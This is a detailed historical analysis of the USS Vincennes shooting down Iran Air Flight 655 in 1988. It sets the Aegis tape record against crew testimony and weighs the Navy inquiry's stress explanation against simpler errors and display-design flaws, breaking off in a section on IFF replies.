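# The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655: Human Judgment Under Extreme Time Pressure

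## 3 July 1988: the seven minutes from takeoff to impact

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, Iran, for Dubai at 06:47 Zulu (Greenwich) time on 3 July 1988, or 10:17 a.m. local time. Airliners shared the coastal airport with the Iranian air force. Two missiles from the US Navy cruiser Vincennes destroyed the plane before 06:55, killing all 290 people aboard. Times below are Zulu and miles are nautical.

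The fullest account of the minutes in between is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of an inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. It draws on two kinds of evidence that often disagree. The cruiser's Aegis combat system, which linked its radar, computers, displays and missiles, recorded on tape the position, height and speed of every contact and most of the buttons the operators pressed. The crew testified to what they remembered seeing and hearing in the combat information center (CIC), the darkened room from which the captain commanded the ship in combat. Investigators merged the two into one timeline, underlined whatever came from tape, and warned that they had estimated some of the other times. No data could be extracted from the display consoles of the captain and his main air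 adviser, so nobody can establish what those two men called up on their screens.

### The gun battle

Iran and Iraq were at war, and the US Navy was in the Persian Gulf to protect merchant ships from attack. The trouble on 3 July began at about 03:30, more than three hours before the flight, when the frigate Elmer Montgomery sighted seven small Iranian gunboats near a Pakistani merchant ship. The number soon grew to thirteen, in three groups. The frigate's crew reported manned machine guns and rocket launchers on the boats. At 04:11 they heard the boats questioning merchant ships by radio and, at about the same time, five to seven explosions to the north. No merchant ship asked for help. At 04:12 the commander of surface operations sent the Vincennes north to investigate, and the cruiser's helicopter flew ahead to watch the boats.

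At about 06:15 the helicopter crew reported that one group of boats had fired on them. They had seen small flashes and puffs of smoke roughly a hundred yards away. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history written for the Navy's heritage command, describes ten rounds of machine-gun fire ahead of the helicopter. Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, took control of the Montgomery and headed toward the boats at high speed. By 06:18 his crew had two groups in view at 7 to 8 miles, and the boats then closed to about 4 miles.

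At 06:39, Rogers asked for permission to fire. Staff at the headquarters of Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the joint task force from a ship in Bahrain, first asked whether the boats were leaving. The Vincennes's crew answered that they were approaching. Headquarters gave permission at 06:41, and both American ships opened fire at 06:43, four minutes before the airliner took off. During the engagement, the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters. Whether Rogers needed to seek the fight is still disputed.

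The entire flight took place during a surface battle. At 06:49 the cruiser's aft gun opened fire on another group of approaching boats. At 06:50 the forward gun jammed with a live round in the barrel. To keep the aft gun pointed at the nearest boats, the officer directing the surface fight turned the rudder 30 degrees while the ship was moving at 30 knots. The ship heeled sharply. Books and loose equipment fell from desks and consoles in the CIC, and the lights in the large displays flickered. According to the U.S. Department of Defense summary, this happened at about the time the crew began calling the aircraft a fighter. The Vincennes stopped firing its guns at 07:03, eight minutes after the missiles hit, having fired 72 rounds at the boats.

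### From takeoff to 20 miles

The first radar report of the airliner put it 47 miles from the ship at 900 feet, directly over the runway. The operators could not judge an aircraft's size from their radar. One operator labeled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every aircraft coming out of Iran. The airliner's transponder was already answering the ship's IFF ("identification friend or foe") queries, which are radio signals that an aircraft's equipment answers with a code. It replied in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use, with the code 6760. The tapes contain no other reply from the airliner during the whole flight.

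At 06:48 the aircraft was 44 miles away at 2,500 feet. The identification supervisor, the petty officer who sorted contacts into friendly, hostile and civil, checked the airline schedule but did not find Flight 655, which had been due to leave at 06:20 and was 27 minutes late. Cox attributes the mistake to that delay, a time-zone difference and the darkness of the room.

The crew were also tracking an Iranian P-3, a military patrol plane, 62 miles to the west. They challenged it by radio, and it replied that it was on a search mission and would stay away from the ship. The aircraft from Bandar Abbas never replied.

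The account of how the contact came to be identified as an F-14 rests mostly on testimony. Several men remembered an early report of F-14s from the compartment where the ship intercepted foreign signals, but the man on duty there denied making one. At 06:50, the identification supervisor announced a military Mode II reply with the code 1100. The Navy associated that code with Iranian F-14s, and the supervisor reported a possible F-14 on the internal voice circuit. Two other men remembered seeing the same code. The system had recorded no Mode II reply from this aircraft, and the signal probably came from a military plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The tactical information coordinator, another petty officer, recalled querying the contact again after the announcement and getting only Mode III.

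The label still spread quickly. Within that minute an operator had tagged the contact "F-14" on the large screen display, the shared map-like picture in front of the captain. The force air-warfare officer, Rogers's main adviser on air threats, reported an inbound Iranian F-14 to Less's headquarters. At 06:51, when the aircraft was at 28 miles, the same officer said that the ship intended to engage at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and asked whether Less agreed. Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link from the Vincennes, so he could not check the ship's description of the contact.

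One officer in the CIC watched the contact climb slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and called "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) to Rogers and the force air-warfare officer. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The U.S. Department of Defense timeline places the call at 06:51. The tapes record the aircraft at 7,000 feet at 29 miles and at 8,400 feet at 25 miles, so the call probably came near the end of that minute or the start of the next. Either way, the officer who made the call was right that the aircraft was climbing, and he spoke more than two minutes before Rogers fired.

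### The radio warnings

The Vincennes broadcast warnings on two distress frequencies, one military (243 megahertz) and one civil (121.5 megahertz), with a separate operator on each. The operator on the military frequency sent the first warning at 06:49, addressing an "unidentified Iranian aircraft on course 203, speed 303, altitude 4000" and asking it to state its intentions. The first warning on the civil frequency followed at 06:50. The operator gave a course, a speed, and a latitude and longitude, and asked the "unknown aircraft" to remain clear.

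As the F-14 report gained acceptance, the warnings on the two radio frequencies began to identify the contact differently. At 06:51 the operator on the military frequency addressed it as an "Iranian fighter", and at 20 miles as an "Iranian F-14". The operator on the civil frequency still treated it as unidentified, telling it, "Your identity is not known, your intentions are not clear." Both operators asked it to turn due west, course 270, and said that it might be subject to defensive measures.

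The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, investigated the shootdown separately. According to UPI (1988), the agency's experts counted seven challenges on the military frequency, which the Airbus had no equipment to receive, and four on the civil frequency. The Navy's timeline lists five military challenges and four civil ones, including one civil call from the frigate Sides. Any claim that the pilots ignored repeated warnings can therefore rest only on the four civil calls.

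No one can know whether the pilots heard those four warnings. Their company had instructed them to monitor the civil distress frequency at all times, but Fogarty thought they probably were not, because they were climbing out and had to talk to two air traffic control centers. Even a pilot who was listening might not have known that the call was for him. The warnings gave the aircraft's speed over the ground, as measured by radar. When the ship was calling an aircraft at 350 knots, the airspeed dial in the cockpit would have shown about 300. The aviation agency found that only one request for identification was specifically coded for the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. That fits the call from Sides, which cited a transponder code of 6760. Sides made it when the aircraft was about 15.5 miles from the Vincennes, little more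 than half a minute before Rogers turned the firing key.

The Vincennes also could not hear the pilots' routine conversation with air traffic control, which would have identified the flight. American warships in the Gulf each had a single radio for the civil band, which they kept on the distress frequency, and retuning it could take an hour.

### From 20 miles to the firing key

The aircraft came within 20 miles of the ship at about 06:52:45, a time calculated back from its taped positions. Rogers had permission to fire at that range but did not. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the investigation, said Rogers held fire because he lacked electronic confirmation. The ship had detected no radar signals of the kind an F-14 gives off. Rogers instead ordered his crew to illuminate the aircraft with fire-control radar. A fighter's warning receiver might have registered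 the beam, but airliners do not normally carry one.

The tapes suggest that the beam was not on the aircraft at that point anyway. Starting at 06:52, the missile system supervisor pressed the button more than twenty times to request an illuminating radar. The system rejected each request because the ship's air-warfare coordinator, the officer who ran the ship's own air-defense consoles, had not completed the authorization. The inexperienced coordinator repeatedly pressed "engage" while his console prompted him to select a weapon. The system assigned an illuminating radar only after Rogers had turned the key.

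Several crew members' memories of this last stretch contradict the tapes. The force air-warfare officer remembered continuous reports of falling altitude. One operator thought the descent began between 25 and 20 miles, another remembered the aircraft descending at 20 miles, and a third recalled an altitude of 7,700 feet at 15 miles, where the system recorded 11,000. But the man speaking on the civil distress frequency remembered reading 10,500 feet, which matches the tape for about 06:53. Investigators and later critics disagreed about why so many of the crew came to believe the aircraft was descending.

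Whether the reports of descent could have influenced the shot depends on when they were made. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded in his review that the heights passed to Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. In Crowe's account, the tactical information coordinator then reported it descending, somewhere between 15 and 12 miles, and Rogers made his decision 20 to 30 seconds later. The coordinator testified that he gave his reports later, at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. The tapes show the aircraft at 12 miles at 06:54:00 and at 10 miles at 06:54:22, so it passed 11 miles at about 06:54:10. Rogers had turned the key at 06:54:05. If the coordinator remembered his ranges correctly, his first report came too late to affect the decision. But other men remembered earlier reports, and Crowe's sequence leaves time for Rogers to have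 heard one.

Within seconds of that moment, the pilot of Flight 655 made a routine position report, leaving 12,000 feet for his assigned 14,000. On the Vincennes, the air-warfare coordinator found the right button, "Standard missile", three seconds after the key turned. The last military warning was still going out, and voices calling for the missile were audible in the background. The ship launched two missiles, the first at 06:54:22 and the other a second later, as the operator on the civil frequency was about to begin another warning. The tape of that channel recorded the sound of the launch. The first missile hit the aircraft at 06:54:43, at 13,500 feet and 8 miles from the ship.

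### The recorded flight

These values come from the U.S. Department of Defense timeline. The 06:49 row is based on the wording of the radio warning, and the other rows are based on recorded system data. Entries without seconds fall within the minute shown.

| Time (Zulu) | Range (miles) | Altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | not given | First radar report |
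| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | 232 | Check of the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | 303 | First radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | Report of an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | 353 | Request to engage at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 25 | 8,400 | not given | |
| 06:52 | 22 | 9,200 | not given | |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | 360 | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | |
| 06:53 | 14 | 12,000 | 382 | |
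| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | 380 | Firing key turns five seconds later |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | First missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | 383 | Impact |

The recorded altitude never falls, and the evidence for the climb comes from two instruments. For about the first three minutes, the consoles took the airliner's altitude from its own transponder, and after that from the ship's radar. The transponder kept reporting to the end, and its last value, 12,900 feet two seconds before impact, is within a few hundred feet of the radar's.

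The reports of increasing speed had some basis, since the aircraft accelerated for most of the flight. But its speed leveled off at about 380 knots in the last minute, while crew members remembered 445 or 450. An Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots, and Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400, so the crew could not have used the true speed to tell them apart. Altitude could have helped, but according to Crist, the tactical information coordinator was reporting a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which at this speed means more than 6,000 feet a minute. The aircraft was actually climbing at about 1,600 feet a minute.

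Several men mistakenly recalled the aircraft being at 7,800 feet at or near the time of firing. One of them, who placed that height at 10 miles, testified that he had not been able to get the figure out of his mind. The investigators found that the air controller supervisor's reading of 7,800 feet was real but came later, when the wreckage passed that height as it fell toward the sea, 33 seconds after the missile struck.

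### How much time there was

Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away and thought he must fire by 10. At 380 knots, the aircraft would cover that distance in about 95 seconds. He turned the key roughly 80 seconds after it passed 20 miles, so he used most of the available time.

The inner limit depended on the ship's weapons and on those the crew feared. Rogers testified that his defensive missiles were less likely to hit a target inside 10 miles. Iran also had Maverick air-to-surface missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, although the Navy had no confirmation that Iranian F-14s carried them. If the crew treated the Maverick as the threat, they had only the 7 miles from 20 to 13, or about 66 seconds, in which to act. The aircraft flew 4 miles in the 38 seconds between the turn of the key and the impact, including 17 seconds before the first missile left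 the launcher. To destroy the aircraft at 10 miles, Rogers would have had to turn the key when it was at 14.

Published accounts give very different figures for the time available, mainly because they measure from different events. The longest figures start at detection. In Fogarty's timeline, 7 minutes 8 seconds passed from first detection to impact, while Crist counted 7 minutes 5 seconds from detection to the decision to fire. These cannot both be exact, because the impact came 38 seconds after the firing key was turned. Both overstate the time Rogers had to think, since for the first three minutes the contact was one of many that his crew was following.

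Fogarty counted about 3 minutes 40 seconds from when Rogers learned of a possible threat, which puts the start close to 06:50:25, when the F-14 report circulated. Crist said "some four minutes" and Crowe less than five. This interval is the best measure of the decision window in the ordinary sense, the time between learning of a threat and the last useful moment to act on it. Rogers did not have all of that time for the aircraft. He regarded the boats as the more immediate danger, and by Crist's account the gun battle and the jammed gun preoccupied him for most of the last three minutes while his adviser followed the air picture.

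Crist's shortest figure, less than one minute, covers only the end, when the aircraft was approaching 10 miles and Rogers could no longer put off the decision. He had already used some of his time by choosing to wait for better evidence when the aircraft was 20 miles away. Instead, he received a false report that it was descending, and he had perhaps 30 seconds to question it.

### From an F-14 to an airliner

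At 07:19 the Vincennes reported that it had "splashed" an F-14, and at 07:27 Less's headquarters confirmed the kill in writing. It was the middle of the night in Washington. Frank Carlucci, then secretary of defense, recalled in an oral-history interview printed in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) that Crowe called to say the Navy had shot down an Iranian F-14, then called again a couple of hours later to say he was no longer sure. By the time Carlucci went in to the Pentagon, officials had found that the plane was an airliner.

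Written reports from the Gulf were slower to change. In a message at 14:45, Less's staff still described the aircraft as a probable F-14, while noting that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai. At 16:30, more than nine hours after the shootdown, the Vincennes again reported that the aircraft had been descending at 7,800 feet, with a speed of 445 knots and a Mode II reply.

The first public explanation repeated the same errors. In a statement that day, President Reagan acknowledged that an airliner appeared to have been shot down and called the shot "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). Crowe told reporters that the plane had been descending and picking up speed as it approached (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Time's *Terrible Tragedy* reports that he put its speed at about 520 miles an hour and its position at least four or five miles outside any corridor that commercial jets normally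 used. That speed is about 450 knots, the figure the crew remembered. The tapes show a speed of no more than 385 knots and place the plane inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3.35 miles from its center line.

A courier took the tapes off the ship on 5 July, and analysts at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, sent their first results on 8 July. The Pentagon did not release its findings until 19 August, when it admitted that the crew had made several mistakes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The same day, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) carried an ABC News report that the airliner had sent only a civilian identification. The Pentagon's published version left out the cruiser's entry into Iranian waters. Crowe had told reporters in July that the ship was in international waters, and Cox records that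 Crowe later publicly admitted this was wrong.

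## The 1988 inquiry and the stress explanation

On the day of the shootdown, General Crist appointed Rear Admiral Fogarty, the director of policy and plans at US Central Command, to lead the inquiry. Fogarty reached Bahrain with five officers on the evening of 5 July, and the next day they began interviewing men aboard the Vincennes, the two frigates and Less's flagship. Two more officers joined by 10 July, one after gathering information from the Seventh Fleet on the cruiser's training. Formal hearings ran from 13 to 19 July, and Fogarty signed his report on 28 July.

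The team soon knew that the aircraft had been climbing, but they could not work out why several men in the CIC believed it was descending. The famous explanation, that stress and expectation had distorted what the crew perceived, came from two medical officers who arrived after the hearings had closed. The evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the flight path.

### Tapes and testimony

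Engineers at Dahlgren copied the tapes from three of the ship's computer systems, which ran the radar, the command displays and the weapons. They lost less than 1% of one minor tape, and an official there called the data as good as any his analysts had worked with. Specialists then flew to Bahrain to compare the record with what each operator had said. For most consoles, the tapes showed which contact the operator had hooked, or selected. The specialists therefore knew what altitude, speed, range and IFF code his character read-out, a small text display, would have shown for that contact, but not whether he was looking at the display.

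The record had another gap. Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a Naval Postgraduate School study of the competing inquiries, that the ship taped its radio circuits but not the internal voice circuits on which the crew reported a descent. Accounts of who said what on those circuits, and when, rest entirely on memory.

Fogarty also lacked data tapes from the other American ships and the airliner's flight recorders and wreckage, which only Iran could have supplied. But men on the Sides testified that they saw the aircraft climbing and answering with a civil code, and intelligence sources confirmed the code. Later disputes have not seriously undermined the finding that Flight 655 climbed throughout its flight.

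The testimony about altitude is stranger than a simple report of descent. Three men gave U.S. Department of Defense investigators both an early and a late figure:

| Crew member | Early memory (feet) | Recorded (feet) | Late memory (feet) | Recorded (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's air-warfare coordinator | 8,000–9,000 at 30 miles | about 7,000 | 6,000–7,000 at the engagement | about 13,000 |
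| Air controller supervisor | 9,000 at 30 miles | about 7,000 | 7,700 at 15 miles | 11,000 |
| Operator on the military distress frequency | 12,000 at 25 miles | 8,400 | 7,800 at 10 miles | 12,950 |

All three remembered the aircraft as higher than it was at first and much lower than it was at the end, so they remembered a climb as a descent. The force air-warfare officer also overestimated its early altitude. He recalled 9,800 feet at 38 to 40 miles, when the aircraft was at about 4,000.

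A recording of the operator on the military distress frequency contradicts his memory. In successive warnings he gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000, 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and the last two figures match the ship's data exactly. He also recalled broadcasting speeds about 100 knots slower than those his colleague gave on the civil frequency, but in each round of recorded warnings their figures are within 13 knots of each other. He read his display correctly for at least the first five minutes of the flight and misremembered it later, so part of the puzzle is about memory rather than what the crew saw.

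Faulty memory cannot be the whole explanation, because other men recalled hearing reports of a descent before the ship fired its missiles. The ship also reported an aircraft descending at 7,800 feet in a message at 16:30 on 3 July, two days before Fogarty landed in Bahrain, so his questions did not create the false figure.

Accounts differ on how many men made the mistake. Crowe wrote that three others supported the tactical information coordinator's belief, while Rogers later spoke of five people at five consoles, but these were not all independent observers. The radar system controller remembered a drop of 5,000 or 6,000 feet, but he said he had heard about it, and his console had no altitude read-out. Several men also recalled the airliner's Mode III code as 6675, although the system held 6760 throughout. Fogarty attributed this to imperfect recall. But several people are unlikely to come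 up with the same wrong four digits separately, so they probably got the number from a display or from each other. Crowe also noted that the men might not have concluded independently that the aircraft was descending.

### The medical opinion

Faced with this mismatch, Fogarty asked the Navy's Medical Corps for help, and it sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to determine whether the situation in the CIC had affected the crew's ability to perceive and relay data. They had at most nine days between the end of the hearings and the date of his report.

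Fogarty drew heavily on their conclusions in four short points. Stress, task fixation (attention locked on one job at the expense of others) and unconscious distortion of data may have contributed greatly to the mistake. The tactical information coordinator and the identification supervisor became convinced that the contact was an F-14 after the brief Mode II reading. The coordinator then appears to have distorted the flow of data in an unconscious attempt to make the evidence fit what he expected, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". Finally, he took a leading role because he saw the officer in the air-warfare coordinator's post as inexperienced and weak. Everyone accepted his reports, which could have influenced the decision to fire.

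Crist was more confident. He reasoned that the coordinator could not have been reading from his display, which would have shown a steady climb, and he considered the medical opinion the most reasonable explanation. He quoted the medical officers, who wrote that when a man has no doubt that the aircraft is an F-14, "the mind may reject incongruent data". Crowe approved the report two weeks later, before its public release, but he called the altitude error the "most puzzling mistake" and wrote that the investigation had not satisfactorily reconciled it with the data.

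### From an expectation to a shouted report

The proposed chain of events begins before the flight. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and F-14s had flown from there every day since. American ships in the Gulf challenged no Iranian F-14s between 2 and 17 June, then seven by 2 July. In the month before the shootdown, they issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and only two to airliners. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, but warships had reason to challenge few of them. The force air-warfare officer testified that the F-14 deployment, intelligence warnings about the 4 July weekend, the Iranian patrol plane and the gun battle had all influenced his judgment.

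The false Mode II reply turned this general expectation into a specific one, that the aircraft was an F-14. After that, the crew could treat missing evidence as support. The aircraft did not answer the radio, which seemed hostile. It gave off no fighter radar signals, but an F-14 pilot can fly with his radar off. The force air-warfare officer listed among his reasons that the ship's signals-intelligence compartment had provided nothing to contradict the F-14 report.

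The crew could not tell a fighter from an airliner by any of these silences. Less's staff had told arriving ships that on the military distress frequency "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". The one Iranian military plane the crew challenged that morning, the P-3, had replied. The coordinator got one piece of positive evidence when he queried the contact again and received only Mode III. It did not change his mind, although Mode III alone could not have ruled out a fighter.

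The explanation also depends on the weakness of the ship's air-warfare coordinator. Before reaching the Gulf, Rogers had reorganized the watch so that his best air-warfare officer sat beside him and ran the air picture. This left the coordinator acting largely as a console operator. The coordinator on 3 July had learned the job while doing it and had not finished the formal qualification. Crist concluded that this removed a second check on what the operators were reporting. According to the medical opinion, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, stepped in.

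From about 15 miles, the coordinator used every pause on the internal circuit to update the range. He testified that he wanted to keep the senior men from being "sidetracked" by the boats. The circuit was meant for the warfare coordinators, but many other stations had joined and crowded it, and the crew had to switch between two circuits as the sound deteriorated. One operator said it was difficult to get information across. The coordinator's constant updates left little room for anyone to correct him. By the end, witnesses said, he was yelling.

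The force air-warfare officer heard these reports and passed them to Rogers. Crist blamed him most severely for this. A glance at the read-out in front of him would have shown the altitude rising, but he trusted one or two petty officers who had always been reliable. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Rogers had also assigned him to speak for the ship on the radio to Less's headquarters during both the surface and air battles, which Fogarty thought reduced his ability to assess the aircraft for himself. The system kept no record of his console, so the claim that he did not check the read-out rests on his testimony.

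Witnesses support most of this chain. Several men heard the F-14 label, the repeated reports and the raised voice, and the force air-warfare officer admitted that he trusted what he heard. The weakest link is the claim that gives scenario fulfillment its name, that the coordinator's mind replaced a rising number with a falling one. The medical officers had no witness to this and inferred it from the difference between his reports and the tapes.

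### What the button presses show

The log of the failed attempts to ready the missiles is the best evidence of trouble in the CIC that does not depend on memory. When the console prompted the ship's air-warfare coordinator to select a weapon, he tried "engage", then "assign", then "engage" again, and made two more wrong inputs at the start of 06:54. Because he had not completed this step, the system rejected the missile system supervisor's more than twenty requests for a radar.

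These inputs, recorded at the time, show that at least one operator made repeated errors, whatever he later remembered. The supervisor's many presses mean less than their number suggests, because his procedure was correct and he could do little except try again until his colleague finished.

Even the air-warfare coordinator's errors do not prove that stress was the cause. A frightened expert might repeat a failed action, but so might a calm man who did not know the sequence, and the coordinator had not completed his qualification. The log is consistent with both explanations. It also has no bearing on the altitude, because a man who presses the wrong weapon button may still be reading his altitude display correctly.

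### Two simpler errors

Fogarty also offered an explanation for the reports of descent that did not depend on distorted perception. In the excitement, the tactical information coordinator might have called out only ranges, which his listeners mistook for altitudes. Or he might have misread his display and swapped the two numbers. The character read-out showed altitude and range along with the track number (the four-digit label the system gave the contact), course, speed, bearing and IFF codes, so a man in a hurry could have read the wrong one.

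The numbers fit this idea closely. The coordinator remembered that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet at 15 miles, which was nearly right, and that its altitude did not change until 11 miles, then fell as he reported it once a mile. Someone who called out the range as "eleven, ten, nine" would have seemed to be describing a plane falling from 11,000 feet to 9,000. That is a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, the rate Crist took from the testimony. The coordinator also remembered the missiles leaving when the aircraft was at 10 miles and 10,000 feet. The range was right, but the altitude was almost 3,000 feet too low.

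The fit could still be a coincidence, since people give round figures like 1,000 feet per mile when estimating. A swap also doesn't explain the air controller supervisor's figure of 7,700 feet at 15 miles, or why some men placed the start of the descent at 20 miles or beyond.

Some of those memories may come from the falling wreck. Fogarty's team traced the air controller supervisor's other figure, 7,800 feet, to it. The missile system supervisor likewise remembered the aircraft at 7,000 feet and 6 miles at impact, when it was at 13,500 feet and 8 miles. Anyone who kept watching his read-out after the missiles struck saw a real and very fast descent. If he later placed the descent a minute too early, he would sincerely remember the aircraft diving at the ship.

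This could explain a false memory, but not a warning shouted before the ship fired. The swapped numbers are a better explanation for the warning. Together, the two errors could account for much of the testimony, and both are compatible with stress, which makes people hurry and lose track of order. But they are ordinary slips, and neither requires anyone to have unconsciously seen a rising altitude as a falling one. Roberts discusses a separate theory that confusion over track numbers led the crew to read the altitude of another aircraft that really was descending.

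### How the opinion became a finding

The public heard about stress before it could read Fogarty's cautious wording. On 3 August, more than two weeks before the Pentagon released the report, the Los Angeles Times' *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus* relayed a New York Times account that investigators blamed the psychological stress of first combat. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* attributed the shootdown to "a case of the jitters" after a gun battle that it wrongly said had ended minutes earlier; the battle was still going on. The crew were new to combat, although they had spent a year training with Aegis.

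On 6 October, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Robert Helmreich, Richard Nisbett, Richard Pew and Paul Slovic testified to a panel of the House Armed Services Committee on behalf of the American Psychological Association. According to Roberts, they based their conclusions on Fogarty's report and the endorsements. In its summary of their testimony, the association said that "predictable failings" of human judgment under intense stress, compounded by complex technology, had clearly contributed to the shootdown. Fogarty had written only that stress may have played a role.

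According to *Peril for Pilots* (Squires, 1988), a newspaper account of the testimony, Nisbett told the committee that people under stress may treat other people's judgments as fact. He thought the Navy could anticipate such errors and reduce them through training. His description of people under stress fits the force air-warfare officer well, whatever caused the petty officer's original mistake.

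Pew discussed the demands on memory when people must leave one task unfinished to start another, as the Vincennes's crew did repeatedly. He also warned that automation may lead operators either to trust a computer's advice too much or to ignore much of its data because there is too much to take in. Only the second problem resembles what happened on the Vincennes. The computer's altitude data were correct, and Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information.

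Helmreich emphasized double-checking. He described two recent airline crashes in which the crews remarked that their systems seemed wrong but did not check. He argued that more training under high stress might have led the Vincennes's crew to stop and examine the information they were relying on. The most important check would have taken the force air-warfare officer a second or two. But a crew must know which report to check, and Crowe wrote that nobody in combat can verify every piece of data.

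Roberts objects that others came to treat an interpretation as fact. Fogarty's team could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so they offered stress as a possible reason. The psychologists then treated it as established and asked for more research on it, Congress funded a program, and the resulting studies cited the Vincennes as an example of how stress affects decisions. Those citations added no evidence about what had happened in the CIC. This is a strong argument that the stress explanation is uncertain, but it does not show that the explanation is wrong. The psychologists also drew on other research, including studies of task switching, that does not depend on Fogarty being right.

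The governing Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) met at Iran's request on 13 and 14 July 1988 and ordered its own fact-finding investigation, which reported in November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the investigators concluded the airliner had followed a flight profile consistent with a commercial aircraft. According to the published excerpts, ICAO (1989) also found the airline's crew properly qualified, with no sign that they were physically or psychologically unfit.

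In December, Iran asked the Council to condemn the shootdown, recognize it as an international crime, and call for compensation and the withdrawal of foreign forces from the Gulf. The Council's resolution of 17 March 1989 did none of these. The resolution, reproduced in ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), deplored the airliner's accidental destruction as a result of "events and errors in identification of the aircraft". The Council named no psychological cause. Its investigation supports Fogarty's account of what the airliner did but does not independently confirm his theory about the crew.

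### Testing the explanation

Other Navy medical staff made the most direct challenge in a draft medical report, which Roberts quotes from Rogers's 1992 memoir *Storm Center*. They accepted that an expectant state of mind can lead to misinterpretation, but considered it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment and all watching their displays for meaningful periods, would make the same perceptual error. They found the crew psychologically ready for operations and recommended no changes.

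The clinicians whom Rogers quotes were probably a different group from the team that advised Fogarty, and disagreed with it. Roberts treats them as the same team, which would mean that they had contradicted themselves. But Fogarty used his team's conclusions in a report dated 28 July, and the clinicians Rogers quotes left the ship only on 7 August, after three days with the crew. Fogarty had also recommended psychological help for the crew as soon as possible, and the August visit looks like a response to that.

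The August objection also has limits. It reached print through Rogers, who had an obvious interest in defending his crew, and the visitors had come to assess the men's health. It is strongest if five people misread five displays separately. If one man called out a descent and the others believed him, the theory requires only one error of perception, followed by faulty memory.

Timing is a more serious problem for scenario fulfillment. The coordinator was convinced from about 06:50 that the aircraft was an F-14, but Fogarty found that the altitudes reaching Rogers on the internal circuit were correct until about 06:53:45. For some three minutes, the coordinator's belief in an attacking fighter did not corrupt those figures, even though a steady climb fitted an attack poorly. Anyone who blames the belief must explain why it took effect only in the final 20 seconds before the key turned. Explaining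 the error as a simple confusion of two numbers avoids this problem, because such a slip could happen at any moment. Rising stress near the deadline could also explain the timing, but nobody measured the crew's stress, so this cannot be checked.

Stress also does not explain why some men erred and others did not. The whole watch heard the same guns and felt the same sharp turn. The operator on the civil distress frequency believed he had heard a report of F-14s, but he remembered the altitude correctly and did not recall hearing that it was falling. The combat systems coordinator never saw a descent. A shared condition can make errors more likely overall, but explaining who made them also requires differences in experience, workload or belief, and one event involves far too few people to separate their effects.

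The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles away, was the closest thing to a comparison group because it followed the same aircraft but was not fighting the boats. Men on the Sides remembered the aircraft climbing, and two recalled identifying it as an airliner. This is what the stress explanation would predict. But the aircraft was not flying toward the Sides, and the ship's crew had not seen the false Mode II reply on their own equipment. Any of these differences might explain why they did better.

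The inquiry's haste and makeup may also have shaped its answer. Roberts notes that families, the public and foreign governments wanted a quick explanation, and that journalists later identified important witnesses Fogarty's team had never interviewed, including commanders on the carrier Forrestal. Roberts argues that psychologists tend to find problems in individuals, and wanted such a team to include systems analysts and sociologists as well. An analysis Roberts favors maps the event as a set of feedback loops, nearly all of which amplified the original error and only one of which worked to correct it. On that view, the failure lay more in how the group passed information around than in one petty officer's state of mind.

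Fogarty recommended that the Navy study how stress affects people working with systems such as Aegis, and consider using psychological profiles to select them. Crist went further and proposed measuring human performance in simulated battles to see how overload affected the players. Unlike the inquiry, such simulations could put many crews through the same situation and change one condition at a time.

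## Misread displays and a reused track number

Fogarty concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed", but his findings include three ways the design made mistakes easy. One device could attribute one aircraft's IFF reply to another. The displays gave altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling. The software also changed the airliner's track number without alerting the crew, and the old number then went to a US Navy jet.

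On this view, the men in the CIC made ordinary slips that better displays would have prevented or exposed. Dotterway (1992) took this view furthest in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis that Roberts supervised at the Naval Postgraduate School. She argued that the men who reported a descent had been reading the jet's data, and that stress mattered less than the inquiry supposed. There is good evidence for the IFF error but much weaker evidence for her theory about the track number.

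### A reply from the wrong aircraft

The ship's computers automatically sent IFF queries once a minute to every contact between 5 miles and a set outer range. They filed each reply under the track number of the aircraft that sent it and showed the reply's code on the character read-out. The identification supervisor could also query a contact himself with a separate device, the remote control indicator. The device accepted replies only from a chosen distance, called the range gate, and did not always match them to a track.

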